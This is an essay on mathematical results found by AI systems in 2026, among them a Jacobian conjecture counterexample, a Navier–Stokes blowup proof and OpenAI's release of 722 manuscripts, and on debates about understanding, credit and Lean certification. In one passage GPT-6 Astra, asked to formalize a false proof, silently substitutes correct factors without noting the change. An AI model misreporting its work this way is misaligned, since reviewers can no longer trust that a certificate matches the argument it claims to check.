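We can split (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a first-degree factor and a second-degree factor in three ways, because any of the three roots can go into the first factor. But if we know how one cubic was split and change its coefficients very slightly, its roots also move only slightly. We can then still recognize the root that belonged to the first factor, as long as it was different from the other two. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) describes the inputs as cubics with one root marked, and the map as removing the mark.

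This map takes in five numbers and gives out four, so Tao has to trim it. Doubling the first factor and halving the second leaves the product unchanged, and he removes that freedom by requiring

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when the two factors share a root, so the requirement also ensures that the marked root differs from the others. Tao then keeps only the products whose t² coefficient is 1, so ad + bc = 1. The other three coefficients can take any value, so the outputs fill three-dimensional space.

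The inputs must also form a three-dimensional space, which is much less obvious. If a is not 0, we can choose a, b and c freely and solve the two equations for d and e. If a = 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1 and d and e are free. Each value of a therefore gives one plane of solutions. Tao shows that these planes fit together without a break at a = 0 by finding three coordinates that describe all the solutions with polynomials.

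In Alpöge's letters, a is x, b is 1 + xy, and c is 1 − (3/2)xy − (1/2)x²z. Twice a times c is then 2x − 3x²y − x³z, the last line of the formula. The first line is the constant term of the product, and the second is twice the coefficient of t. The three colliding points turn out to be the three ways of splitting t² − 1/4, regarded as a cubic whose t³ coefficient happens to be 0:

| Alpöge's point | First factor | Second factor |
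|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | t² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | t − 1/2 | t + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −t − 1/2 | −t + 1/2 |

The cancellations can now be explained too. Since the map can be undone locally, its determinant is never zero. Every nonconstant polynomial over the complex numbers is zero somewhere, so the determinant must be constant, and all 1,329 coefficients vanish at once.

Tao was left with one surprising coincidence, that the equations b²c = 1 and bc = 1 have a single solution, although equations of those degrees could have had six. The choice of which coefficient to fix also matters. Fixing the coefficient of t³ at 1 looks more natural, but then ac = 1, so a can never be 0 and the space of inputs has a gap. Tao wrote that he did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why his choice worked.

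In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) supplied an explanation in August. Perfect cubes such as (t − 1)³ trace out a curve in the space of cubics, and each possible choice of quantity excludes the plane of cubics where that quantity is 0. The construction works exactly when this plane touches the curve, but not as closely as a plane can. Fixing the t² coefficient works, but fixing the t³ coefficient doesn't, because its plane touches the curve as closely as possible. Many earlier explanations had shown only that some choice works. Van Dobben de Bruyn derived the full answer from a more general theorem about which spaces of this kind are equivalent to ordinary flat space, and he used no AI.

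### More counterexamples

Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to regenerate it from the idea. Avigad's account requires much the same ability, and mathematicians soon had it for Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and David Speyer with another geometric picture, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through one point, as two do through any point outside a circle, so the point alone does not determine the line. Gao used this idea to build maps in every dimension above two. They can send as many different points to the same place as one likes, and Gao showed that several of them are not simply Alpöge's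 or Gallagher's examples with extra coordinates added.

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derives essentially Alpöge's map in a different way. Its author wondered whether x + x²y + x³z, a simple extension of the polynomial x + x²y, could be the last component of a counterexample. Somebody could have tried this decades ago, though it seems more worth trying once people know that a counterexample exists.

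Other mathematicians applied the result to related questions. Earlier work had shown that several conjectures are equivalent to Keller's, and that if his is false, counterexamples of very restricted forms must exist. De Bondt (2026), in *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, constructed such a counterexample in 90 dimensions, in which each component is a single variable plus the cube of a linear expression. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

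Some of this activity may have added little. Weinreich counts tens of sequels within a week, many written quickly with AI. Gao reports having the main idea and using Claude Fable 5 to help with the proofs and the writing. But the explanation does not depend on how many of the sequels are good. A reader can test it, for example by using it to predict that fixing the t³ coefficient will fail.

### Distances, logic puzzles and operators

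The Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 concerns the unit distance problem: among n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? In a square grid with spacing 1, a typical point has four others at distance 1. If we shrink the grid so that points that were √65 apart are now 1 apart, a typical point has 16, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², and each sum gives eight directions. Using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways raises the count further, but it grows slowly.

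In 1946 Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better than this. For any ε > 0, he expected fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough. A disproof needs arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε > 0, so no single arrangement is enough. Alpöge's formula is a counterexample by itself, but to understand this disproof a reader has to follow an argument about an infinite family of arrangements.

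The October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about the logic problem 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n statements satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three statements, such as "A or B or not C". There are 2ⁿ choices. Methods faster than trying them all had long existed, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed positive δ. If δ were 1/10, every ten extra statements would double the minimum time. The refutation is an algorithm that, for every positive δ, takes less time than 2^(δn) once n is large enough.

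OpenAI released its version on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean, and Anthropic posted another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. An algorithm is suited to simplification because people can remove or replace a part and see whether the rest still works. A shorter version that runs just as fast also shows which parts of the original were necessary. By that measure, people quickly learned something about the algorithm. However, simplifying a proof does not always explain it, as McCune's eight-step version of EQP's proof shows.

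In early December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a smaller space that an operation maps into itself, such as the axis of a rotation in ordinary space. The question was whether every suitably well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space, a Hilbert space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operation that has none. A specialist can read five pages in one sitting, so this result will be a useful test of how much a proof's brevity helps mathematicians rework and explain it.

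### Why the Jacobian explanation came so fast

Alpöge's post contained no proof beyond a formula and three points, so a good write-up can't have been why mathematicians were able to rework and explain the result. The lack of one may even have helped, because nobody felt obliged to follow Fable's route and people could look for any explanation that fitted the map. Counterexamples and algorithms allow this freedom because they are useful apart from the arguments that led to them, whereas a theorem that something never happens usually leaves nothing to examine except the proof.

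The ideas behind Alpöge's map, which include multiplying polynomials, resultants and the symmetric functions of roots, are classical topics that thousands of mathematicians know. The formula was also short, which made it easy to check and share, but EQP's proof was short too, so familiarity is the bigger difference. The topologists who struggled with Thurston's theorem on foliations could ask its human author but lacked much of the background.

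The problem was also famous. By 21 July the post had drawn more than 20 million views, and Tao, Speyer and Daniel Litt had all tried to explain the map. A counterexample of the same length to a conjecture that few people care about might go unexplained for years.

These cases are drawn from the successes, so they are weak evidence of how often mathematicians can rework and explain AI results. They do show that mathematicians can understand an answer found by AI within days, even when it comes with no reasons. They don't show what Fable itself understood. Brute force was so unlikely to succeed that the model probably used some structure, but not necessarily the marked roots.

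### Credit for the explanation

Weinreich quotes Tao's proposal that some of the prestige for finding a proof first should go to "the humans who successfully verify and digest such proofs". Tao developed the idea in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM) in Philadelphia that July. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports him saying that nobody gets a medal for peer review. He also argued that canonization, the process by which a result enters the mathematics taught to the next generation, is the most valuable stage and the hardest to optimize with AI.

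Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, calls checking a flood of machine-written papers boring and doubts that it will ever be prestigious. He also expects companies to automate it. He fears that mathematicians will become messengers between an AI that proves and an AI that explains, like a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice will win a game or draw both, but deserves no credit. Weinreich presents Tao's post as an example of such relaying, calling it a report of "AI-generated thoughts".

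Tao himself disclosed less than that. He used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations. The comparison fits Andy Jiang better, since he found his explanation with AI, but it doesn't fit van Dobben de Bruyn at all. Even a messenger can be useful, because other people can learn from an explanation no matter who found it. But the messenger may lack the understanding that a university would be hiring him for. Weinreich's remedy is "co-ownership", under which anyone who can show an author's command of a paper, even after publication, could claim a share of it. Journals would decide how to test such claims.

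Van Dobben de Bruyn's paper suggests how mathematicians already share credit. It attributes the theorem behind the counterexample to Alpöge and Andy Jiang together, so a comment on social media was credited alongside the discovery. But the explanation is in an appendix, and the main text is a new theorem, which van Dobben de Bruyn can list on a CV as usual. Bessis's honor code still seems to apply, and people who explain a result without also proving something new are still at a disadvantage.

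### Tsimerman, Klainerman and new concepts

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal at the same congress and announced that he was taking leave to work at an AI company. At the end of his medal lecture, he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would produce conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. "I believe that some version of maths as it exists today will be lost," he said, adding that it was fine to grieve. If he is right, AI will soon digest results too, and invent the concepts that make this possible.

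The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thought it irresponsible to say this so confidently to an audience that included young researchers. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he objects to treating mathematics as a closed system, a description Hinton also used. AI is suited to settling conjectures within an established field, because people have already formulated the question and developed most of the concepts. Klainerman does not think success there is evidence that a machine could create a new field.

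His main example is the equation of degree five. The quadratic formula uses only arithmetic and a square root, and similar formulas with higher roots exist for degrees three and four. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula covers every equation of degree five. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by studying the rearrangements of an equation's roots that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For example, the equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. We can swap √2 with −√2, but not with √3, because their squares are different. Only four of the 24 rearrangements are allowed, and they form what is now called the Galois group.

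Galois found that an equation can be solved using arithmetic and roots exactly when its group breaks down into sufficiently simple pieces. The equation x⁵ − 2 = 0 meets this condition, but x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 does not, because its group contains all 120 rearrangements of its five solutions. Abel had proved that no general formula exists for fifth-degree equations, while Galois's criterion shows which individual equations can be solved this way. Groups also turned out to be useful in nearly every part of mathematics. According to Klainerman, Abel's original proof "has been essentially forgotten".

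The contrast shows what a theorem can lack. It is a weaker argument about AI, because it describes an achievement that machines have not yet matched and gives little reason to think they can't. Klainerman offers two reasons. First, training improves a system against a fixed objective, and he asks what the objective would be for discovering calculus or genetics. Second, language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them. But Galois had no such objective either, and he also learned from finished texts, including Lagrange's work on rearranging the roots of equations.

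Tsimerman's forecast also goes well beyond the Jacobian episode. AI found the map and one of the first explanations of it, but that explanation used old concepts. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that the results are "abysmal" when people try to get machines to ask mathematical questions. The survey by Jiang and colleagues, of which Tao is a senior author, still lists generating conjectures and concepts among its five priorities for progress. Buzzard's judgement may already be out of date, because systems were improving so fast in 2026.

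Klainerman and his colleagues wrote a proof of the stability of black holes that is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual one. He would welcome an AI proof of a problem he cares about as the start of "a further phase of research", in which he would look for its essential ideas and develop them into concepts. Tsimerman expects machines to do that work too. Tsimerman's case would be much stronger if an AI system introduced a definition that mathematicians then needed for problems the system had not been given, as they came to need Galois's groups.

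## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. It filled 166 pages of prose and 616,000 lines of Lean, while the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was 216 characters long. Gamburd, writing twelve days later, knew of nobody who had said publicly that they had read the whole text.

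### Which problem OpenAI settled

The equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid. If u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force, such as the push of a propeller, then

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right-hand side is the sum of the push from high pressure towards low, the friction, which evens out differences in speed, and the outside force. Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u. It contains the velocity twice because the fluid carries its own motion, so a fast flow can intensify itself. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. He left open whether a flow that starts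 out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blowup.

Charles Fefferman's official problem description for the Clay Institute offers four statements to prove. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space or in a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that some smooth initial flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on a limited region for a limited time. For every positive viscosity, the energy stays bounded but the speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

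Statements A and C can both be true, so the theorem did not settle whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which restates the result to compare it with an older exact solution, calls the unforced alternatives "untouched".

The difficulty lies in keeping the force smooth. We can take any flow we like, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over f. If the flow blows up, the force usually does too, and we have proved nothing. A model with a single number shows how to avoid this. Let v be a speed that feeds on itself and also suffers friction:

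dv/dt = v² − v + f

If we want v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, we need f = 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. But if we take v = 1/(1 − t) + 1/2, the force we need is 1/4 at every moment. The speed still becomes infinite, but the added 1/2 cancels the infinite part of the force. OpenAI's proof also starts with a flow that would need an infinite force and then corrects it, although the corrections take up most of the 166 pages.

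### A vortex with ripples

The flow is a spinning column that gets thinner and longer relative to its width, "like spaghetti" according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Fluid spirals in towards the axis, speeds up like a skater pulling in her arms, and escapes along the axis in both directions. Each time the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 10,000, the column's radius shrinks 100-fold, its volume shrinks nearly a million-fold, and the fastest speeds grow slightly more than 100-fold. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of the speed, so the column's energy falls by a factor of somewhat less than 100, even though the speed grows without bound.

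Farther out, the fluid circles calmly and needs no force. In the ring between the column and this calm region, the two flows do not match, and only an infinite force could hold them together. The proof adds ripples there, which OpenAI calls pulses. Suppose that half the fluid in a ripple moves outward at speed 1 and spins 1 unit faster than the average, while the other half moves inward at speed 1 and spins 1 unit slower. The ripple's velocity averages zero in both directions. But the outgoing fluid carries more spin than the incoming fluid, so spin travels outward. Multiplying outward speed by extra spin gives 1 × 1 for one half and (−1) × (−1) for the other, which average to 1. Ripples can therefore move momentum to where it is missing, so the outside force does not have to.

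The ripples grow by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, until friction damps them. Reversing a ripple does not reverse the momentum it moves, because the two sign changes cancel, so two families of ripples can supply momentum in only a limited range of directions. The vortex has to be designed so that the missing momentum falls within that range. It is also slightly lopsided, because in a perfectly symmetric vortex the ripples near the middle plane would have no difference in speed to draw energy from.

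### The layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most people who looked for blowups simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved bounds on the errors. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 dissertation under Diego Córdoba in Madrid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the two build an infinite sequence of layers, each a harmless flow, and combine them in an "infinite cascade" that blows up.

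The version for a fluid driven by heat is the easiest to picture. Alpöge and Buckmaster, in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, start with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. If a little warm fluid rises, colder fluid surrounds it and buoyancy pushes it up further, so a faint ripple grows. That ripple then amplifies a finer one, which amplifies a still finer one. If the stages take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one second.

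Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose waves with heights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are added together, each half as wide as the last. The heights add up to 1, but every wave is as steep as the one before, so the slope of the total never approaches a fixed value. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup with a rough force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Córdoba and two colleagues (2025) did the same for the heat-driven fluid, using what they called an "infinite chain" of pendula.

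Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University set out to make the force smooth, with help from several language models. They succeeded on 15 August 2026 for the Euler equations and the heat-driven fluid, and had a Lean proof a week later. They and Coiculescu also extended a theorem about fluid seeping through a porous material, in which the force had been smooth in space but not in time.

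| Who and when | Fluid | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | without viscosity | rough |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, August 2026 | without viscosity | smooth |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | without viscosity | none |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | with viscosity | smooth |

In a public statement quoted in Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first proof a language model gave them "the most horrendous I have ever read". Two specialists who already knew Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work had to extract its main ideas. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster then explained these to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, which Tao found "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. By October, *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) had taken this work further by removing the force altogether in the porous case.

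Both routes use an unstable flow to amplify ripples. In the cascade, the growing layers produce the blowup, whereas in OpenAI's proof the vortex is already collapsing and the ripples supply the momentum it lacks.

### The rumour and the credit

By its own account, OpenAI started on 1 September because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was a distorted version of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress. The company gave all four statements to different groups of AI agents, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and shared the best insights between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours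 putting the proof into Lean.

Alpöge and Buckmaster made their results public shortly before midnight on 7 September, twelve hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether the company's models had benefited from them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Klainerman repeats Buckmaster's account of a conversation in which Buckmaster said he would go public and someone at OpenAI asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Scientific American reported that the company denied all the allegations. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that the affair raised the question of whether researchers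 can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the drafts made any difference. Both sides agree that the rumour did, and even a false rumour is useful if it persuades someone that a problem is within reach. They disagree about how much the proof draws on earlier work. The European Mathematical Society said that the solution follows a strategy "closely related" to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Fan Zheng. OpenAI said that its proofs differ significantly from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, and Alpöge himself thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had. The ripples play different roles in the proofs, which supports OpenAI on the mechanism. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story, had spent years showing that one could construct forced blowups explicitly, and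 OpenAI leaves them out of the manuscript's section on previous work.

The race also delayed the explanations. Alpöge and Buckmaster had planned to spend more time on a readable version, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers they released instead "can only be described as AI slop". Lance Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that people were now using Lean as a "time-stamp" to claim a theorem before they had written a clear explanation of it.

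### Twenty-five Fields Medalists

On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own process would be "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

On the same day, Tao (2026) announced *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a joint declaration by 25 Fields Medalists that several thousand people later signed. According to the Korean reporter Hong (홍, 2026) in *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협*, its central claim is that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goals of conceptual understanding and insight. The medalists added that understanding takes time and depends on people talking to one another, and they warned that the same problem could spread to other intellectual work.

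This is Bessis's argument, now endorsed by winners of the profession's highest award, and it is open to the same charge of moving the goalposts. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, answered a version of that charge in an interview for *数学在被毁灭？* ("Is Mathematics Being Destroyed?", 2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. Two friends had told him that mathematicians sounded like ditch-diggers complaining about excavators. Smirnov suggested thinking of an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster but may smash what slower workers would have preserved.

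The comparison exaggerates the damage, because a proof does not destroy any ideas, and anyone may still look for a better one. But a proof can remove the reward for looking, as Thurston found when people left the field of foliations. Smirnov objected mainly to long proofs of famous conjectures, and we can test his objection by checking whether anyone kept looking for better proofs afterward.

### Who read the proof

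Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai almost immediately rewrote the argument in a readable form, in two papers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, September 2026) reconstructed the vortex, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, November 2026) added the ripples. Together the papers run to more than 280 pages, much longer than the original.

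Lei and Ren went beyond tidying the proof. They introduced a simpler, linear model of the column's core, which explains why the construction uses that particular flow along the axis. They also streamlined the corrections. The ripples now balance all the missing momentum in one step, whereas in OpenAI's text they first balance only the largest part. Lei and Ren also calculate the pressure once in each round of corrections instead of repeatedly. Changing steps like these without breaking the proof is good evidence of understanding in Avigad's sense. Even so, both papers include the sentence "We claim no original mathematical contribution". That is a modest description of 280 pages of work, and it would receive very little credit under Bessis's honor code.

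Other specialists asked how far the result depends on its assumptions. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that flows sharing key features of OpenAI's stay smooth if the force is analytic in space. Being analytic is a stricter condition than being smooth, because an analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is smooth but vanishes outside a limited region, which a nonzero analytic force cannot do. A reader of the theorem alone would not guess that the difference between smooth and analytic forces matters.

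*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses hardly any of the details of OpenAI's proof. It takes any smooth flow, brings the fluid to rest in a small region and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup there. The two flows don't interact, so the combined flow blows up too. If the fluid starts at rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can produce a blowup, provided the measure of change gives little weight to fine ripples. The paper appeared in September, when hardly anyone could have studied all 166 pages of OpenAI's proof. So mathematicians can build on a theorem before they understand its proof, despite Bessis's doubts.

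We learn little about water from the blowup solutions. Klainerman calls them "highly unphysical" and probably very unstable, and says he would once have considered it professional malpractice to encourage anyone to construct one by hand. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all but exceptional starting conditions. The answer did not surprise experts much either, so most of what there was to learn was in the proof. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity ten years ago, but the day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on What's new, that people now widely expected one.

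### What Lean certified

According to Gamburd, an outsider rebuilt the Lean code on 17 September and checked which axioms it used. That supports the theorem, but it doesn't show that the 166 pages are correct, because the Lean proof is not a line-by-line translation of them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a school exercise to show how a Lean proof can differ from the argument it is meant to formalize. The exercise is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The Lean version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without any note of the change, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original proof.

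Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the text needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. A bound on the effect of pressure is stated and proved differently in Lean. The first mismatch looks harmless, since a smooth function has derivatives of every order, and they do not claim that the text is wrong. But the written proof could contain an undetected mistake even though the theorem is certain. Lei and Ren's papers are better evidence that the written argument works.

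### Demonstration and certification

Gamburd calls the two things that were separated here demonstration and certificate. A demonstration, from the Latin for "to show", happens only when somebody sees why a statement is true. A certificate makes the statement certain, and can do so without showing anyone why it is true. He borrows a comparison from the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is rather different from climbing it. Gamburd argues that for three centuries the only way to make a theorem certain was to show it to a person, so the single word "proof" covered both.

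He calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true but the people who believe it cannot understand it and accept it on authority. Medieval articles of faith were like this. He thinks mathematics will reach its turning point when a journal publishes such a result, a prize rewards it and mathematicians build on it. He would count a result as mathematics only once one person has understood it and can show the next person why it holds.

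Gamburd anticipates the objection that mathematicians rely every day on theorems whose proofs they have never checked. He replies that they are accepting a promissory note, because the proof exists in ordinary language and anyone with the training could read it. Relying on a proof that nobody can read means taking it on faith.

By this standard OpenAI's proof was a promissory note for understanding, which Lei and Ren supplied in about two months. Gamburd allows for this, since he says the 166 pages are readable in principle and his worst fears are about later proofs. Parts of the text even demonstrate something in his sense, such as the reason for making the vortex lopsided. Tao could interrupt Buckmaster on the phone with questions, but readers of OpenAI's proof had nobody to ask, because no person had worked out the argument.

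The reply is less convincing about the past. It assumes that a trained reader could always work through a cited proof, but the topologists at Orsay got stuck on Thurston's 1976 theorem, and Robertson and colleagues gave up on Appel and Haken's proof. People kept citing both. Whether a proof is readable depends on how much time someone will spend on it and whether an expert can help, so there is no sharp line between an unread proof and an unreadable one. A famous theorem will attract readers like Lei and Ren, but a dull one of the same length may never be read, and then it makes little practical difference that somebody could have read it.

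Gamburd also overstates how much a certificate depends on authority. He compares those who can question the prover to a clergy, but OpenAI published its code, and an outsider could rerun the check. A sceptic still has to trust the kernel and compare the formal statement with Fefferman's, but this takes far less trust than believers had to place in a priest. The certificate gives people good reasons to believe the theorem but doesn't explain why it is true.

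His distinction matters most for proofs too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. He expected such proofs "before too long", and the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared two months after he wrote that.

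## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

Lei and Ren needed about two months to rework the Navier–Stokes proof, a single proof of a famous theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. They contained solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Even if every manuscript was correct, mathematicians could not read them nearly as fast as the model wrote them.

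### What OpenAI published

OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had settled more than 100 long-standing problems besides Navier–Stokes, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model made some headway on roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Tao had complained that companies announce successes without saying how often they failed, but in this case OpenAI did publish the number of attempts.

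The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and the other two relied on a construction from it. None of the three had come with Lean code. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Verge.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Lean had not necessarily checked their main theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that readers need to test AI-generated code before relying on it. By 12 November nobody had systematically tested the code in the release. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon, the blogger counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem,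 though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Manuscript 194, one of the 38, is about a conjecture that Christer Lech made in 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a number that measures how complicated a shape is at a point. A smooth point of a curve has multiplicity 1, and a point where two smooth branches cross has multiplicity 2. Lech conjectured that multiplicity can't go down under a certain well-behaved kind of extension. The manuscript presents a proof of the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. The blogger thought even the corollary was impressive. Anyone who wants to rely on the full result still has to find a specialist who has read the written proof.

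### Why OpenAI published them together

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it wanted "to push the frontier of human knowledge" and help mathematicians make further progress. It also wanted to keep testing its models on mathematics while it worked towards releasing this one to scientists. It had taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It promised better citations and exposition in future, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

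By publishing the manuscripts quickly, OpenAI at least let people see what it had done, an advantage it did not mention. If a company keeps a solution secret, a doctoral student may spend two years on a problem that is no longer open. If it announces the solution without the proof, it creates one of Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas, where nobody can build on the result or get credit for proving it.

However, none of this required OpenAI to publish manuscripts that were not ready. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes a warning from OpenAI's own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The company could have posted a list of solved problems with the finished Lean files, and held back the other papers until somebody had edited them. That would have delayed some correct proofs but spared outsiders some of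 the work of finding the company's mistakes.

### Two results in computer science

Some of the theorems are useful before anyone reads their proofs. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at junctions so that every corridor has a guard at at least one end. A quick method is to pick a corridor with no guard at either end, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. No two corridors picked this way share an end, so any plan needs a separate guard for each of them, and the quick method uses at most twice as many guards as necessary. Computer scientists wanted to know whether a fast method could guarantee a smaller multiple, such as 1.99 times.

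They already had a conditional answer. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles where each variable gets one of a fixed list of labels. Each rule connects two variables, and the label of either determines the label of the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means that a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts believe have none. If Khot was right, no fast method could guarantee a factor below two for the guards unless all those problems have fast methods too.

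OpenAI's model proved Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, and the catalogue lists Lean code for the proof. Many papers had proved results of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then ...", and their conclusions now hold without the "if". Researchers who rely on those results can use the new theorem even if they never open the manuscript. This is the best argument for having many correct results. Counterexamples can help in a similar way. The catalogue includes one to Sidorenko's conjecture about networks, so people can stop trying to prove it.

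Another manuscript in the catalogue is about Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. If the numbers are 3, 8, 14 and 21 and the target is 25, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 + 14 = 25. Trying every selection takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni suggested splitting the numbers into two halves, listing all the sums from each half, and looking for one sum from each list that together add up to the target. For 100 numbers, each list has 2⁵⁰ entries, which is enormous but far less than 2¹⁰⁰.

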